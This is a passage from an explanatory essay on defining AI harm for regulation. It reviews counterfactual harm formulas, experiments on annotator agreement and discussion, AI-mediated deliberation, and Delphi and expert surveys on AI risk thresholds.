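Hanna replies that the counterexamples aren't fatal, and that some of the trouble arises because philosophers often assume that we always have strong reasons to avoid harming people. If some harms are trivial, a definition isn't faulty for including them, and we need other parts of moral theory, such as accounts of rights and desert, to determine which harms matter. Feit defends the counterfactual account in a similar way, but *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that his defence fails.

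Lawmakers have a more practical reason to keep the word, since it is already in their laws. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, count more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Drafters can still follow some of Bradley's advice by listing specific outcomes instead of using the word, as California did when it set a threshold in deaths, injuries and dollars. This avoids arguments about whether a death is a harm, but somebody still has to decide whether the AI model caused a given death, which raises the same problems of preemption and baselines.

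### Equal averages, different harm

Two teams of computer scientists and philosophers tried to make the definition precise enough for a machine to apply. Both use causal models, sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes. Researchers can change a variable, such as whether a patient took a drug, and calculate what would have happened to the same patient.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. With treatment 1, half of the unaffected 40 per cent recover on their own, so both treatments have a survival rate of 80 per cent. The results for 100 patients differ once we ask what would have happened to each of them without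 treatment:

| Outcome per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Survive, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

The last row is the harm. To calculate it in general, Richens and colleagues choose a default action, here no treatment, and compare each person's outcome y under the actual action with the same person's outcome y* under the default:

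expected harm = Σ P(y, y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

U is the person's utility, a number for how good the outcome is for her. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Expected benefit is the same sum with the subtraction reversed, and comes to 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm always equals the difference in average utility between the action and the default. This is 0.3 for both treatments, so anyone who looks only at averages will be indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues let a decision-maker subtract a penalty for harm, λ times its expected amount, from the average utility. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

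They also applied the method to a published model of how patients respond to different doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In that model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the drug's average effect by only 2 per cent.

The method's weakness is that it needs more information than death rates provide. The table's figure of 10 avoidable deaths depends on assuming that the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered on their own and those who would not. If we knew only the death rates, 50 per cent untreated and 20 per cent treated, the number could be anything from 0 to 20 for either treatment. No trial can measure this number directly because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A regulator would need to know how the treatments work as well as how many patients survive.

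### A default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On their definition, an act harms someone if her outcome is below that level and choosing the act over some alternative caused that outcome instead of a better one. Their test for causation allows some facts to be held fixed as they actually were. In Batman's case, the cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and, if the default is being alive, harmed him.

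Beckers and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead on a motorway. Its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over, but the crash is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured. His welfare is 0.5, compared with 0 if the cars had collided and 1 if he had been unhurt. If the default is 1, the car harmed him. But they also define "strict" harm, which requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. The manufacturer gave the car only two options, the fence or no action. Because no action would have been worse, the manufacturer can say that the harm was not strict. Bob says that the car should have alerted him and that he would have steered round the obstacle. If the model includes this third option and Bob is right about his driving, the harm was strict. He and the manufacturer can now see that they disagree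 about which options to count and how well he drives.

The two teams discussed each other's work and then criticised it in print. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient, who then has a terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, then prescribing the drug was the default and did no harm under the other team's definition. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be the proper thing to do. We can instead compare the drug with no treatment, in which case it did harm.

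They answer with a case in which a soldier is drowning and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The second sniper kills him. If we hold fixed that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the definition of Beckers and colleagues implies that the officer harmed him, even though he would in fact have died either way.

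Richens and colleagues also describe two stories with the same causal structure. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. They expect readers to say that Alice harmed Bob in the first story but not in the second. No formula based only on causes and utilities can give both answers. They therefore distinguish "direct" harm, which excludes the effect of Alice's action on what Eve does, from "total" harm, which includes it. People then have to say which kind they mean, much as Chalmers's disputants do when they put subscripts on "freedom".

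The exchange led both teams to agree that a claim about harm is incomplete until someone supplies a default. They didn't reach a shared definition, and neither team offers a general rule for choosing the default.

### What happens when the baseline moves

Later work has mostly kept the comparison but changed the baseline. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares an expert who uses a decision support system with the same expert working alone, so the system does harm only when it causes the expert to get a prediction wrong that they would otherwise have got right. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions and measures how many people do worse under the one that is better on average.

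In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show what can go wrong when there are more than two options. In their invented example, one in six patients with latent tuberculosis dies within a year if untreated, and the rest stay as they are. On strong antibiotics, half are cured but have some side effects, and half develop a highly drug-resistant form of the disease. On weak antibiotics, one in six is cured without side effects, and the rest develop a less resistant form.

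Suppose a clinic changes treatment whenever the new one harms no more patients than it helps. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm at most half of the patients, so the clinic adopts them. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones also harm at most half, so the clinic switches to those. Both changes pass the clinic's test, but weak antibiotics fail it when compared with no treatment, because they leave at least two thirds of patients worse off.

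This happens because the rule counts a small harm the same as a large one and takes a new baseline at every step. If the clinic had compared both drugs with no treatment, it would have stopped at the strong antibiotics. The "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum associates with moving baselines for AI models happens in a similar way.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful if it lowers average utility. This definition always ranks treatments consistently once people have agreed on a scale for utility. But they show that one plausible scale puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while another reverses the order. The definition also can't distinguish between the two treatments with 80 per cent survival. People who think it matters whether a patient died of the disease or of the drug will see that as a serious loss.

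### Choosing a default

The method has ruled out several simple definitions. The billionaire case shows that harm doesn't require a bad state, and the operation case shows that a decline from an earlier level isn't enough for harm. Batman's heart attack shows that whether someone would have been better off without an act is a separate question from whether the act caused the damage. The tuberculosis case shows that counting harms while ignoring their size can produce a circular ranking. Defenders of the counterfactual account usually respond to such cases by adding a distinction, which is also a kind of progress.

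The cases don't determine the default, which is the outcome that the actual one should be compared with. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who dies of a brain tumour that an AI system failed to spot. The system is more accurate than doctors overall, but a doctor would probably have caught this tumour. The family compares the patient's death with what a doctor would have achieved. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy, so the comparison should be with results that were possible under that policy. The two sides can agree on every fact about the system and the tumour and still disagree about what the hospital owed this patient, as opposed to its patients in general.

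Facts such as how often waiters get tips, or what doctors usually do, can inform the choice of a default. But whether a custom gives someone a claim, or whether a passer-by has the same duty to treat a patient as a doctor does, is partly a question of values. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree about the default, and they treat disputes about euthanasia as disagreements of this kind.

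The choice of baseline in the waterworks dispute is also partly a question of values. Under the developer's baseline, once one careless company has released a dangerous model, nobody who releases an equally dangerous one does any harm. The town may reasonably object to that on grounds of values rather than fact.

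## Experiments on discussing hard cases

Suppose the developer and the evaluator stop trying to define harm and turn to examples. Working alone, each marks the same 100 incident reports "harmful" or "harmless". Then they discuss the reports they marked differently. Researchers have tested versions of this procedure in controlled experiments, mostly with annotators, who are paid to label short texts online. The experiments give fairly good evidence that discussion helps people apply a definition they already have, but much weaker evidence that it helps them agree on what a definition should cover.

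### Scoring agreement

If the two give the same label to 80 of the 100 reports, their raw agreement is 80 per cent, but some of that is luck. Suppose each marked half of the reports harmful. Two people who tossed coins would both say "harmful" a quarter of the time and both say "harmless" another quarter, so they would match on about 50 reports without reading any. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two raters, corrects for this:

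κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a common scale, 0.6 is at the top of the "moderate" band. Fleiss's kappa measures chance-corrected agreement among three or more raters.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when harm is rare. Suppose two raters each mark ten of 100 reports harmful, with no overlap. They agree on the 80 reports that both consider harmless, so their raw agreement is 80 per cent even though they have not agreed on a single case of harm. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, which makes kappa about −0.11.

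*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at OpenAI built a filter for harmful text. Only 0.04 per cent of the user prompts in one sample involved self-harm, so an annotator who never used that label would still agree with a perfect auditor 99.96 per cent of the time. For each category, the team therefore audited ten texts that annotators had marked as harmful and ten more that its model rated as likely to be harmful.

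Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because two people who make the same mistakes agree perfectly. To measure accuracy as well, experimenters need tasks with an official answer.

### Arguing under a fixed definition

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, whether a sentence implied that a named person had lived in a named place. The workers had to follow official guidelines, roughly as an official applies a statute to a case, and some of the rules are odd. Holding national office in a country counts as having lived there, but working in a place does not. Workers must also ignore anything they know from elsewhere. One sentence mentions Bush and "his secretary of state". A good argument for "yes" is that someone with a secretary of state must hold national office. A worker who wrote only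 "He was president" was relying on outside knowledge.

In MicroTalk, a worker answers, writes a justification, then reads an earlier worker's argument for the opposite answer and decides whether to switch, without talking to any other worker. On ten difficult sentences, 51 workers who only answered were right 59 per cent of the time, and 116 who went through all the steps were right 71 per cent of the time. Writing down a reason may account for much of the gain, because the second group was already right 66 per cent of the time before reconsidering.

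Arguments also misled people. In an early version, almost as many workers gave up correct answers after reading bad arguments as gave up wrong answers after reading good ones. When Drapeau and colleagues wrote the opposing arguments themselves, workers changed 46 per cent of their answers, compared with 20 per cent when other workers wrote the arguments, but the changes were no more likely to be in the right direction. If this holds for the waterworks dispute, the side with better lawyers will win more concessions even if its case is weaker.

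The complete system, which kept only workers whose justifications used relatively complex prose, reached 84 per cent accuracy on twenty sentences. A majority vote among workers who only answered reached 58 per cent, and adding voters didn't help because most of them were wrong. However, the official answer to all twenty sentences was "yes", so anything that made workers more likely to say "yes" would also have raised their scores.

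*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single argument with a live chat. The software pairs workers who disagree, and they exchange messages until one ends the conversation. Each can then meet other partners, so a lone dissenter who persuades one person gains an ally who can persuade others. The team tried MicroTalk's filter for complex prose and was surprised that it did not improve the quality of the workers. The team instead trained workers to recognise a good justification and gave each guideline a short name that they could cite.

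Chen and colleagues reused the twenty sentences and added three. Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among 38 workers who chatted and by 6.8 points among 12 who only read an opposing argument. Chatting also took longer, averaging nearly four minutes of a worker's time, compared with about 14 seconds to reconsider a written argument.

Their second task was a word puzzle. From "business", "card" and "knot", for example, workers had to pick a word related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The best answer is "card", because a knot is a unit of speed. Twelve workers' accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent after discussion. Expert testers had already confirmed that each puzzle had one best answer, and most people can see that such an answer is right once somebody explains it. The waterworks dispute has no answer that the parties could recognise in this way.

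### Disagreements that survive discussion

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied which disagreements people can settle through discussion. They recruited 316 workers and put them in groups of three, each with one member who disagreed with the other two about the case. Some groups were given an official definition and judged sentences about where people had lived or died. Others judged whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic, without a definition. After two rounds of written discussion under pseudonyms, each member privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label.

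Groups were less likely to resolve a case when their members blamed a fuzzy definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of resolution were about three quarters lower when everyone in a group blamed the definition than when nobody did. Workers gave these explanations after the discussion, so failing to agree may have made them more inclined to blame the definition. But some workers on the first task said that looking up the definition had resolved their disagreement, and some on the sarcasm task complained that they had nothing to look up. Surprisingly, once the model controlled for the reasons people gave, sarcasm groups were no less likely to reach agreement than other groups.

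Discussion also made individual workers more accurate on the sentences with official answers. Workers who only looked at the sentences again did not improve, and neither did workers who saw that others disagreed but not why. These two comparison groups had only 24 and 26 members. If the finding is right, a facilitator has to pass on people's reasons as well as their answers, as Delphi studies do with experts.

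Groups where one person did most of the writing resolved more cases than groups whose members all wrote about the same amount, and were right more often when they agreed. This goes against what most facilitators are taught. Perhaps the person who wrote most was often the one who had understood the rule. That explanation would not apply to a dispute about values, where nobody has a rule to explain.

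### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

Knowing in advance which cases are worth discussing would save a lot of time. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, ask each rater for a range of acceptable scores instead of a single one. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, a rater who would accept anything from 0.1 to 0.9 finds the comment ambiguous. If one rater accepts only 0.1 to 0.2 and another only 0.7 to 0.8, both are confident and they disagree.

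The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity. To measure disagreement, Chen and Zhang compare the overlap between ranges with the overlap expected by chance, much as kappa does with labels. Suppose the evaluator accepts 0.2 to 0.4 and the developer accepts 0.3 to 0.6. The developer's range covers half of the evaluator's, while a range of the same width placed at random would cover about 30 per cent of it. The two therefore agree somewhat more than they would by chance.

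When an item is ambiguous, raters get more context, such as the comment a Wikipedia editor was replying to. A small group discusses each disputed item and writes a guideline for similar cases. Chen and Zhang then gave the context or the guidelines to raters who had taken no part in the discussions. Their experiment is therefore closer than the others to drafting a rule that other people will have to apply.

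They tested 50 online comments for toxicity and 50 pairs of words for similarity, and looked at the worst tenth of the items on each measure:

| Remedy and target | Toxic comments | Similar words |
|---|---|---|
| Context, for the most ambiguous items | 25.7% less ambiguity | 21.4% less ambiguity |
| Guidelines, for the most disputed items | 11.2% less disagreement | 22.2% less disagreement |

A tenth of the 50 items is only five, and extreme scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway. But scores on the same items did not fall significantly with the wrong remedy, so this tendency is probably not the whole explanation.

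When raters used the guidelines on all the items, they did not disagree significantly less, and the average disagreement rose slightly. The guidelines seem to have been too narrow or too vague to help. One group decided that "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic", which settles only a narrow set of cases. Another said that demeaning or condescending statements were likely to be toxic, but people who disagree about "toxic" can easily disagree about "condescending" too.

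Chen and Zhang also simulated applying each remedy only to the items that seemed to need it. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell, but not by a statistically significant amount, which is unsurprising given that at most a fifth of the items received a remedy. The practical lesson for the waterworks is to check first whether the report is incomplete. If it doesn't say whether the pumps stopped for ten minutes or ten days, the parties should find out before they argue about whether the harm was severe.

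### Sorting disputes about harmful content

Companies that label harmful content already use something like this method. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues held regular sessions on borderline cases and on texts that outside annotators and internal auditors had labelled differently. They then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more examples. They recommend the practice, but they used it while building a product and had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the sessions helped. They also scored the annotators against the auditors' labels, so scores would rise as annotators learned the company's definition of harmful content, even if that definition was poor.

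In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) looked more closely at why people disagree. For each of six languages, three fluent speakers read Reddit comments in their original threads and said whether each might be toxic. If they said yes, they answered further questions about what the comment implied and about whom. Agreement on the first question (Fleiss's kappa) ranged from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish, and was 0.35 in English. Experts labelled the English and Dutch comments and students labelled the rest, so expertise did not obviously produce more agreement.

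The researchers then asked the English annotators to go back over their disagreements and sort them by source:

- Error: somebody had made a mistake.
- Orthogonal: the answers differed, but all of them were correct.
- Conditional: the disagreement followed from an earlier one.
- Subjective: the annotators read the comment differently but accepted each other's reading as valid.
- Disjunct: none of the other categories fitted, usually because one annotator rejected another's reading.

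In one orthogonal case, annotators interpreted a comment about police violence at a Belgian protest differently but did not really disagree. One thought it said that the police behaved badly compared with the protesters, while the others thought it said only that the police behaved badly. Before the review, annotators gave identical answers for between 34 and 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside orthogonal cases, they gave identical answers for at least 72 per cent of comments on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective.

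Encouragingly, much of the apparent disagreement about harmful speech turned out not to be real. But Schouten and colleagues reviewed only 47 of the 499 English comments, and chose them from those where the annotators already agreed on the opening questions, including whether the comment might be toxic. The review therefore left out disagreements over those questions, which would matter most to a regulator. The annotators also judged themselves which of their disagreements were real.

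### Letting a model draft the statement

Another approach is to use an AI mediator. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, the Habermas Machine, to write statements that a divided group could endorse. Members of small British groups first wrote down their opinions on subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. The model drafted group statements from these opinions, the members criticised the drafts, and the model revised them.

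Tessler and colleagues report that the 5,734 participants in the experiments found the model's statements clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the model's statement in 56 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had no preference. Groups were also less divided after AI mediation, but not after members only shared their opinions. The team got the same results with a citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the country's population.

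Critics have mostly accepted the results but questioned their significance. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls the findings statistically sound, but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic deliberation. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that few researchers have tested whether language models perform such tasks well. *From Argumentation to Deliberation* (Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues, 2025) notes that in an earlier study of AI-written consensus statements (Bakker and colleagues, 2022), only half of the questions divided the groups, and the model beat the alternatives by similar margins whether or not a question was divisive. The study's data are not public, so outsiders can't easily check whether the statements resolved any serious conflict.

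Endorsing a definition shows only that people agree on its wording, as when all the parties to the waterworks dispute signed the sentence about "severe harm". Participants in the British groups did move closer together in their views, but they were discussing policies such as universal childcare rather than definitions. A mediator for definitions would need a further test. After endorsing a statement, the members could sort twenty new cases separately, and the researchers could check whether their kappa had risen. Newer models would probably write better statements than one from 2024, but that would make this test more important, because people would have less reason to notice that they still disagreed.

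### People with little to lose

The workers in Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment earned about six dollars an hour, and those in Cicero about seven. They had no reason to care whether "lived in" covered more people or fewer, and they could change their minds without explaining themselves to a board or to voters. By contrast, the developer in the waterworks dispute faces a six-month halt if the evaluator's definition prevails, and the companies that negotiated real thresholds had money and reputations at stake.

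The workers had little at stake, and what they did have often pushed them towards agreement. Schaekermann and colleagues offered them 50 cents for each case where the whole group chose the expert answer, but ended up paying every group that agreed on one of the two labels. The British participants had real opinions about Brexit, but their group statements were not binding on anyone.

A better test for regulation would give participants opposing interests. An experimenter could pay half of the annotators for each incident the group calls harmful and the other half for each one it calls harmless, then see whether discussion still raised kappa. The test would also be better if the groups wrote the definition themselves. In the "lived in" experiments, someone else had already decided that national office counts and city jobs don't, which is the kind of decision that the developer and the evaluator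 dispute.

### When the minority is right about harm

Kappa can also rise when discussion makes the labels worse. Suppose four of five annotators think a forum post is harmless, and the fifth recognises a phrase that people use to threaten members of her community. If she gives way during the discussion, agreement rises from 80 to 100 per cent, but the group discards the only useful information it had about the post.

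In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) describes a sentence from work on prejudice against autistic people that is hard to classify on its own. The surrounding text shows that its writer is drawing on the debunked idea that vaccines cause autism, and an annotator who doesn't know how that idea has fed stigma could easily miss the harm. Rizvi had annotators label sentences alone and then relabel some together, and they used the joint session to simplify the label categories. Such discussion lets people who recognize a harm change the categories used to label it.

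Schaekermann and colleagues cite Solomon's argument that dissenters often hold data or insights that a group loses when it pushes for consensus. Solomon recommends encouraging dissent and having separate groups discuss the same problem. Schaekermann and colleagues also cite Nemeth's finding that jurors changed their minds more often and felt surer of the verdict when they had to be unanimous. A regulator could mistake that confidence for evidence that the group got the answer right.

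In the researchers' own experiment, groups split two to one ended up with the majority's answer about half the time. The researchers took this as evidence that members weren't just following the majority. But the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved, so the result doesn't show how often a lone dissenter won the others over. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, was better than human mediators at presenting the majority's position, but not significantly different in how well it included the minority's.

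A group can discuss a case without having to agree on it, which is the best reply to the objection. The "irresolvable" option gave workers an accepted way to stop without agreeing, and the categories in ToxiREX let annotators record why they still differed. A regulator could keep every reviewer's label and reasons, then attach different duties to different levels of agreement. For example, a developer might have to file a report if two of five reviewers call an incident harmful, and to halt if four do.

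Recording every disagreement would also preserve many careless mistakes. In ToxiREX, errors explained the disagreement on 2 to 21 per cent of the reviewed comments, depending on the question. It therefore makes sense to discuss a case first, so that people can correct mistakes and supply missing context, and then record any remaining disagreement. The regulator still has to decide whether two reviewers or four should be enough, which depends on how much worse it is to miss a harm than to raise a false alarm.

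## Expert surveys and Delphi panels

The regulator in the waterworks dispute could take its questions to specialists instead of annotators. It might ask fifty of them whether evaluators should test a model with its refusals turned off, and count the answers. This survey would show what experts think before they have heard each other's reasons. A Delphi study shows the same experts what the others said, then asks them again and lets them change their answers.

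### How a Delphi study runs

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, described the Delphi method in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). They asked seven experts to imagine themselves as Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The experts answered five questionnaires instead of discussing the question face to face. They explained their reasoning, asked for data, and received anonymized information from one another. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and their last from 167 to 360.

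Most studies now follow roughly these steps:

1. The organisers choose a panel. They either draft statements themselves or ask open questions and build the statements from the answers.
2. Panel members rate each statement anonymously, often from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and give reasons.
3. The organisers send back a summary of the ratings and reasons. They may also reword statements that people found unclear.
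4. Members rate again, and may keep or change their answers. The organisers repeat the feedback and the rating until the panel meets a rule for consensus or has done a fixed number of rounds.

*Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship, peer review*, a study of editors-in-chief of anaesthesia and pain journals, is a typical Delphi study. In the first round, the editors answered open questions and could raise as many issues as they liked. Two researchers sorted the answers into themes, and the editors then completed two rounds of rating, with an optional fourth round to validate the results. Some organisers also test the statements before the panel sees them. The protocol in *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* includes a pre-test to catch ambiguous wording.

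### When has a panel agreed?

There is no standard rule for deciding when a Delphi panel has reached consensus. Diamond and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, reviewed 100 Delphi studies and found that 98 were meant to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was the percentage of members who agree, and the typical cut-off was 75 per cent. Other studies check how widely the answers vary, or whether they have stopped changing between rounds.

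These rules can produce opposite results from the same answers. Suppose twenty specialists rate three statements about the waterworks trial from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

- "Evaluators should switch refusals off." Three specialists answer 1, one answers 3, nine answer 4 and seven answer 5. Six of the twenty have changed their answers since the previous round.
- "The baseline should be a search engine." Ten answer 1 and ten answer 5. Nobody has changed.
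- "The limit should be 25 points." Four answer 2, eleven answer 3 and five answer 4. One person has changed.

| Rule for consensus | Refusals off | Search engine baseline | 25-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% answer 4 or 5 | Pass (80%) | Fail (50%) | Fail (25%) |
| The middle half of the answers spans one point or less | Pass (1 point) | Fail (4 points) | Pass (0.5 points) |
| At least 90% are within one point of the median (the middle answer) | Fail (85%) | Fail (0%) | Pass (100%) |
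| No more than 15% changed since the last round | Fail (30%) | Pass (0%) | Pass (5%) |

The panel is evenly split on the baseline, yet its answers are perfectly stable. Its ratings of the 25-point limit meet three of the four consensus rules, although most members have no opinion on it. A regulator who picks the rule after seeing the ratings can therefore report almost any result.

### What 166 experts thought about thresholds

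Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, surveyed experts in a single round, without feedback. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and 166 took part. The survey had 98 statements about when a threshold should trigger extra precautions, who should set it and how. The researchers scored answers from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree", so a mean near zero could indicate that the group was divided or indifferent.

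| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Different thresholds should play different roles and use different metrics | 1.13 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
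| Some thresholds should depend on training compute | 0.28 |
| Training compute alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |

Training compute, the amount of computation used to make a model, is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what the model can do. Experts' answers varied more on whether to base any thresholds on it than on any other statement in the survey. Responses differed partly by employer. People in the private sector averaged −0.17 on whether a compute threshold should be used to select models for further scrutiny, while everyone else averaged 0.79.

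On some other questions, the experts seem to have been unsure rather than divided. For example, 13.7 per cent said they didn't know whether there should be at least two tiers of compute threshold, and 24.2 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. Almost a third took neither side on whether thresholds should be numerical.

They also had no clear favourite way to justify a level of acceptable risk. Expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other dangerous industries 0.61, and weighing costs against benefits 0.59. Copying the risks people seem to accept in everyday life, such as driving, scored −0.02. For capability thresholds, they preferred to start from threat models (1.05), which describe how a model could lead to harm, and gave weaker support to uplift studies like the waterworks trial (0.61).

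The strongest agreement in the survey may be partly agreement on wording rather than meaning. "Thresholds should be future-proof" had the fourth-highest score of all 98 statements, and "thresholds should be enforceable" had the fifth. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have interpreted each statement in different ways. "Future-proof" could mean that a threshold should survive changes in technology or that somebody should keep updating it, which is almost the opposite. The questionnaire specified the second meaning, but some respondents may have missed this in such a long questionnaire.

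"Capability threshold" has the same problem. Schuett and colleagues defined it by both a model's capabilities and whether its safeguards are adequate, but noted that others define it by capabilities alone and treat safeguards as the response to crossing it. The new model in the waterworks trial might cross a capabilities-only threshold because of what it can do with refusals off, but it might not cross one under the survey's definition if its refusals are good enough.

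This affects what the experts agreed to. They gave a score of 1.23 to the statement that companies should add safeguards when a model exceeds a capability threshold. If exceeding the threshold already means that the safeguards are inadequate, the statement is nearly true by definition. If it means only that the model has a certain ability, the statement implies that a company should add safeguards even when it thinks its existing ones are enough. The developer and the evaluator could both strongly agree with the statement and still disagree about the new model.

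### 272 experts and 24 risks

The largest Delphi study of AI risk so far gave its panel much more help with terms. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel assessed 24 risks, from discrimination to multi-agent failures, and 214 members completed every round. Members rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

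Everyone saw the same written definition of each risk. For "dangerous capabilities", it covered AI systems with abilities that increase their potential to cause mass harm, such as deception, weapons development, cyber-offence and spreading copies of themselves. The panel also had a severity scale with five levels and ten kinds of harm. Three of the ten columns looked roughly like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
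|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

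The regulator could use the scale to classify the harm at the waterworks, but might not like the result. The scale lists a city-wide power cut as an example of minor harm, so one town without water for a day would probably be minor too. A disaster that killed 60 people would be "substantial", the middle level, even though it would pass the threshold for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

Six experts tested the scale before the study and explained their reasoning as they used it. They thought the $10 billion threshold for catastrophic losses was too low, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. The researchers did not adjust the level below, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between "severe" and "catastrophic". The same level may also represent different amounts of harm in different columns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity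 to 100 million deaths than to one million, and say that settling such comparisons would take a separate Delphi study.

Each expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The panel's average probability of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was 21.5 per cent if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 12 per cent with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The researchers kept the description of those precautions short to avoid steering the answers, but they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

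Saeri and colleagues do not report how far answers moved between rounds, so readers can't tell how much agreement existed at the start and how much came from the exchange of reasons. Individual comments show that some ratings changed. One expert raised the vulnerability of schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" after reading the others' arguments. Another believed the majority had failed to think through how false information spreads, and kept the original rating.

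For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers defined consensus as at least 90 per cent of answers falling within one point of the median and a majority falling exactly on it. (They give that majority as more than 60 per cent in one place and more than 50 per cent in another.) By the end, the panel had reached consensus 81 per cent of the time when its median rating for a group was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14 per cent of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable".

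Part of this difference may come from the rule. If the median is 5 on a scale that stops at 5, more than half of the panel must have answered 5, so the panel automatically meets the weaker version of the majority requirement. A median of 3 does not guarantee this. The experts may also have been more certain about extreme cases, as Saeri and colleagues believe.

On severity, the experts differed most about the probability of catastrophe. The researchers did not apply a consensus rule to severity because they wanted to keep each expert's uncertainty instead of forcing it into a single rating. They think the disagreements about vulnerability are mostly factual, so better evidence could in principle resolve them. The disagreements about responsibility, such as how much to blame a company that supplied the computers for somebody else's model, are mostly about values, so more rounds would be unlikely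 to settle them.

### Agreeing on a rating without agreeing on a definition

The panel received definitions that it had not written and was not asked to approve. Two experts can both put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent when one is thinking of engineered diseases and the other of a financial collapse. Averaging their answers gives a figure for "dangerous capabilities" but does not show that they mean the same thing by the term.

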